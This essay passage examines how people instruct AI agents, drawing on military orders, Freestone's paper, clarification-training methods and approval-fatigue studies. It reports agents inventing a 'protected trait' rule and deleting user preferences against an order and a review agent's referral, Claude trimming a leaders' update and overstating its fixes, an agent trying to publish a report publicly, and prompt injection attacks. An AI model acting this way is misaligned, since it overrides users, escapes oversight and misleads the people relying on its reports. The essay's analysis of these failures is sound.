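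During very long runs, the system also replaces the earlier part of the transcript with a summary, so the agent has to rely on a secondhand account of its own work. This happened twice to Mythos 5. In roughly 5 to 25 per cent of its answers to Anthropic's questions before the first summary, it acknowledged that it might affect real systems. After that summary, the figure fell almost to zero and stayed there while it published the package. After the second, it rose to about 40 per cent. The first summary may have left out the doubts and the second may have restored them, but Anthropic does not explain the changes, and they come from a single run.

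When an AI agent passes parts of a job to helpers, they depend on what it tells them. A public quarrel in November 2026 gives a disputed example. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company called Keeper, accused Claude of sabotaging his code. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that he had asked a rival Google model to check for sabotage, which was a leading question, and that the same model summarised the logs. Kozloski published four redacted exhibits from the logs.

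Keeper's head of machine learning says he told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference members had about looks, unless it made the system less accurate, and that Claude agreed. Within an hour, a helper agent had called ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside. Half an hour later, another helper set aside skin tone too. If his account is accurate, the helpers added their own rule to the order, as Nolan may have added the word "attack".

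Two days later Claude shortened an update for the company's leaders. It kept the statement that ethnicity was excluded but cut the mention of skin tone, so the leaders could not object to the skin tone change. A review agent then said that a human should decide. The agent repairing the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". Keeper says that about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all those preferences.

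Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anything. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* ("Claude makes up rules for itself"), a company spokesman blamed some of the behaviour in such complaints on excessive caution, saying Claude held too tightly to rules it had formed during long tasks. That explanation fits Kozloski's timeline better than sabotage does, because the review agent tried to refer the question to a person.

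One disputed case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a relay can lose the origin of an instruction as well as some of its words. In November a different agent started a new task with the rule that "skin tone is protected". If the new agent received only the rule, it could not tell that another agent had made it up. Hamilton and Broome obeyed the signals to PQ 17 without knowing the reasons for them, but they at least knew the signals came from the Admiralty.

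## Fixed formats, stated purpose and confirmation as remedies for AI agents

Armies responded to misread orders with standard forms, statements of intent and back-briefs. People can use all three with AI agents. Freestone, writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, thinks they help but will never make plain English safe for commanding an agent in serious work. According to a notice in the 2026 paper, Freestone's views are not necessarily the army's.

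### Freestone's case against plain English

Freestone treats every message as an attempt to control what the receiver does without force. He compares kinds of message by how complex they can be, how ambiguous they are, and how much the receiver must already know. In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning and the programmer has to spell out everything the computer needs. English can be just as complex, but much of its meaning depends on context. Freestone doubts this will change, because language evolved among people who were partly rivals and who talked mostly to gossip, remember and entertain.

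He places military language between the two, because officers still depend on their shared training for what the protocols leave out. For example, an order rarely needs to include an instruction to avoid casualties.

An agent also has to turn an English request into something exact, such as a computer command or the entries on a website, and may lose the sender's intent in doing so. Freestone's example is "book me flight to Melbourne next Wednesday, some time around 7, economy". He asks which Wednesday the user means, how close to 7 pm the flight has to be, and whether the agent may guess. The request also doesn't say whether 7 is morning or evening, and Freestone himself assumes evening.

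Much of Freestone's caution concerns deception. A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so an outsider can hide an order in a web page that the agent reads, a trick called prompt injection. He compares this to an enemy putting false orders on a radio network.

He recommends that the army use language models only for office work such as summaries and translation, where mistakes do little harm. In his view, agents should not issue orders, talk to other agents or operate a person's computer, and a human should approve any output that leads to outside action. Where the army does use agents, he wants tight permissions, structured prompts if practical, and back-briefs as a minimum safeguard. He also wants agents to have a lower rate of misunderstanding than armies tolerate between people.

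### How far the argument holds

Programming languages are a less useful standard than Freestone suggests, because somebody has to decide what a program should do before writing it. No programming language has an exact expression for "write a tactful reply to this complaint". A programmer would have to replace tact with something countable, such as the number of apologies. The program would be unambiguous, but it would produce apologies rather than the tactful reply the sender wanted. People now give agents many jobs that nobody could specify in code.

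Freestone quotes a 2001 paper which explains that programming languages frustrate beginners because the computer can't infer anything from context or ask for clarification. Models can now do both to some extent. In the tests with deleted passages, Claude Opus 4.5 did well when background information was missing but much worse when a rule or limit was. Freestone is therefore right about facts that only the user knows, but too pessimistic about what a well-informed reader could work out. One of his better arguments, which has little to do with language, is that an army can court-martial an officer but not an agent, so it has less influence over what the agent does.

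Some of his claims about agents are out of date. He calls them a new technology, says that most writing about them is speculative, and finds them far from reliable enough for consumers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one company running research agents overnight and another that had made a largely unsupervised mode the default for all 550 employees. These examples make his advice that humans should write the army's code look dated, but they come from a vendor and mostly concern programming, so they don't show that an agent can run a battle or book a flight.

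His view of prompt injection may need revising too. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, outside researchers tried 72 hidden attacks ten times each. None worked on three recent Claude models running with an automated check, but nearly 6 per cent worked on a rival system. His warnings about ambiguity have lasted better, since the models that overlooked the two meanings of "finalize" were recent.

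### A form for the flight

Suppose Nina, who lives in Sydney, sends Freestone's request to an agent on Monday 12 October 2026. She is giving a talk in Melbourne at 9 am on Thursday the 15th and wants to fly the evening before.

If the agent replied with a form, Nina would have to change "next Wednesday" to 14 or 21 October and "around 7" to a time in the morning or evening. She would also see blanks for the departure airport, the return journey and the highest price she would pay. Like the five-paragraph order, the form shows what has been left out to the sender, who is most likely to know the answers.

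The strictest version of this idea is a battle management language, an artificial language for giving orders that people, simulations and machines would all interpret the same way. Ulrich Schade and his colleagues, whom Freestone quotes, insisted that it could not be a natural language because it had to be unambiguous. It would be especially useful to allies who speak different languages. But according to Freestone, nobody has yet produced one that works both between people and between people and machines.

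Freestone cites no trial in which agents made fewer mistakes with structured prompts. The best evidence is indirect. Agents handled missing details better than ambiguous verbs, possibly because of the empty fields in their tools. Software already requires such fields. A mapping service, for instance, may need a destination before it returns a route. However, the agent usually fills in the fields and can guess, so a form works better when the user has to complete it.

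A form doesn't check whether an entry is true, so it can be complete and unambiguous but still wrong. For example, Nina might click on the wrong row of the calendar and enter 21 October, a week away from the correct date.

### Saying what the flight is for

Nina also tells the agent that she needs to be in Melbourne for a talk at nine on Thursday morning. The agent then finds that the 7 pm flight has no economy seats left. If it had only the form, it might book business class, the 7 am flight on Wednesday, or the 7 am flight on Thursday, each of which matches most of the details she gave. But the Thursday flight would land only about 25 minutes before her talk. Because the agent knows the purpose, it can reject that flight and offer her an economy seat at 9 pm on Wednesday, two hours later than she asked for.

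A stated purpose therefore helps an agent catch a bad substitution. The form could not prevent that error because Nina had no way of knowing that the flight was full. There is little direct evidence on whether stating a purpose helps agents. The tests in which removing background did little harm are inconclusive, because the agents could still carry out the rest of the instruction, and a purpose matters most when they can't. A better test would give agents the same order with and without its purpose and then make the plan fail, as Shattuck did with his company commanders.

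Telling an agent the purpose of a task can also lead it to substitute an action that the sender would have forbidden. Anthropic reports that when Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. This would presumably have served the purpose of the upload by making the report available, but it would also have made the report public. An automated check blocked the attempt. Nina should state her limits along with her purpose, for example that the agent may change the time but must ask before spending more than $300.

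### Reading the plan before the agent acts

The agent now tells Nina that it will book the 9 pm flight on Wednesday 21 October, so that she is in Melbourne for her talk on Thursday the 22nd. Nina knows that her talk is on the 15th, so she notices her mistake. If the agent had only read back "21 October", she might have approved it, because she had entered that date. The back-brief works better because it connects the date to something else she knows. Neither check would help if the organisers had moved the talk online and not yet told her.

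The evidence that people catch errors this way is mixed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including planning a trip and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the study varied how much people could take part in each stage. Taking part helped people fix imperfect plans and mistakes in execution. But it didn't help them judge when to trust the agent, possibly because wrong plans looked plausible. It also took a lot of mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

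*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, found that people judged a model's plans more accurately when the model explained them, though the explanations had little effect on trust. When the model refined its plan, people showed signs of trusting it more but did not judge its plans significantly more accurately. If that result holds up, Nina might leave a long exchange about her flight feeling reassured and still not notice that the date is wrong.

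An agent can also offer more than one plan. *COA-GPT* (2024), a project sponsored by the US Army, gave a language model extracts from military doctrine and information about a mission. The model proposed several courses of action, and staff revised them in plain language until they chose one. Comparing alternatives may reveal an assumption that would go unnoticed in a single plan.

### How CIGAsk trains a model to ask

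A back-brief comes after the agent has expanded the request. An agent could save work by asking about a gap first, but it has to recognise the gap and then ask a question whose answer fills it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method for training agents to do both.

One example is the question "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a company's accounts. The table gives figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user wants 2019. A model that had only been prompted to clarify asked for more context. The user repeated that he wanted the operating loss carryforward, and the model gave a wrong figure. The model trained with CIGAsk asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and then answered correctly.

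Training starts with a small language model that has already learned to imitate about 1,300 example conversations. The model makes five attempts at each practice question. In each attempt, it can answer at once or first ask a simulated user up to three questions. The simulated user is another AI model that has been given the practice question's intended meaning. Training then uses three rewards to reinforce what the better attempts did.

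The first reward is for the final answer, scored from 0 to 1 by how closely its words match the correct one.

The second reward is for useful questions. A frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates how likely the correct answer is with the user's reply in the conversation and again with the reply deleted. The gain from the question is

gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it).

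Suppose the reply "as of 2019" raises the probability from 20 to 60 per cent. The gain is log 3, or about 1.1, which the method multiplies by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.33. If a vague question only makes the user repeat himself, the probability stays at 20 per cent and the reward is zero.

The third reward depends on whether people had labelled the practice question ambiguous. If it is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking about it and loses 0.3 for not asking. If it is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking, so a model that always asks is penalised on every clear question. Asking instead of not asking changes the reward by 0.6 for ambiguous questions and 0.3 for clear ones, so the model loses more by failing to ask when it should than by asking when it shouldn't. A vague clarifying question still earns the 0.3 when the practice question is ambiguous, but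 it misses the second reward and probably leads to a worse answer.

Li and colleagues tested versions of a model with seven billion parameters on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text.

| Version of the model | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
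| Untrained, chooses whether to ask | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| After imitating examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful questions | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the ambiguity reward | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

Without the ambiguity reward, the model rarely asked questions and more often answered its own. It still asked when the reward for useful questions was removed, but its answers afterwards were worse. When the model being trained judged its own questions in place of the frozen copy, the answer score fell to 0.607.

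CIGAsk still asks for clarification too often. Only about 16 per cent of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, and if the test had the same share, roughly three in five of the model's clarifying questions went to users whose request was already clear. It asked much less often on two sets of general knowledge questions, in 6 and 9 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues ran each version once, on fairly small models, with a simulated user who always cooperated. Their model only answered questions, so a wrong guess could not delete a file or buy a ticket.

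*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measures whether asking a question improves the result of a whole task. During training, the agent restarts several times from the same point in a conversation, asking a particular question in some runs and carrying on as it normally would in others. The difference in success between the two sets of runs is the value of the question. A small additional model learns to predict that value, and the agent asks only when the prediction is above zero.

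In their example, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking the user about his favourite airline would reveal something about him but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when he has to arrive would. Nina had already answered the second question by stating her purpose.

CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of the researchers' settings, which also used simulated users. On travel tasks it succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent for the best alternative, but its lead on telephone-company tasks was less than one point.

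### What questions, approvals and long instructions cost

A clarifying question takes up the user's time even when it doesn't help. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a separate model to ask questions for an agent doing retail and airline tasks. Without this model, the agent succeeded 15.4 per cent of the time. Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task, and success fell to 14.9 per cent. After it was trained with a reward for information gained, it asked 1.3 questions per task, and success rose to 17.8 per cent. When it was instead trained to ask questions that another model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2 per cent.

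Approval requests can take less time than questions because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command but reject 39 per cent of plans. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because they want to add something to it. Still, the contrast suggests that people look harder at one plan than at a long series of commands.

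In an experiment for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result while replacing these approvals with an automated check. People might be more careful with their own files, but they would probably also tire. Even a single confirmation can go unchecked. Several people handled Short's reply to Washington, and none of them compared it with the order.

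Users can avoid confirmation prompts by writing standing permissions. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one. Many of these permissions let the agent run any Python program, and therefore almost any command in practice. The users who wrote them may have thought they were granting something much narrower.

Longer instructions can also cause problems. Freestone points out that learning a strict enough prompt format is much like learning to program. A general warning never to guess can make a model leave valid tasks unfinished. And the more rules a user writes, the more likely two of them are to conflict. OpenAI's rule to post only on Slack, for example, conflicted with the contest's rule to submit on GitHub.

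Nina might have told her agent months ago to always choose the cheapest fare, never to book a flight that lands after 10 pm, and not to interrupt her during meetings. Each rule made sense when she wrote it. The cheapest flight to Melbourne that gets her to the talk leaves at 9 pm and lands at about 10.35. Nina is in a meeting until six, and the flight has two seats left.
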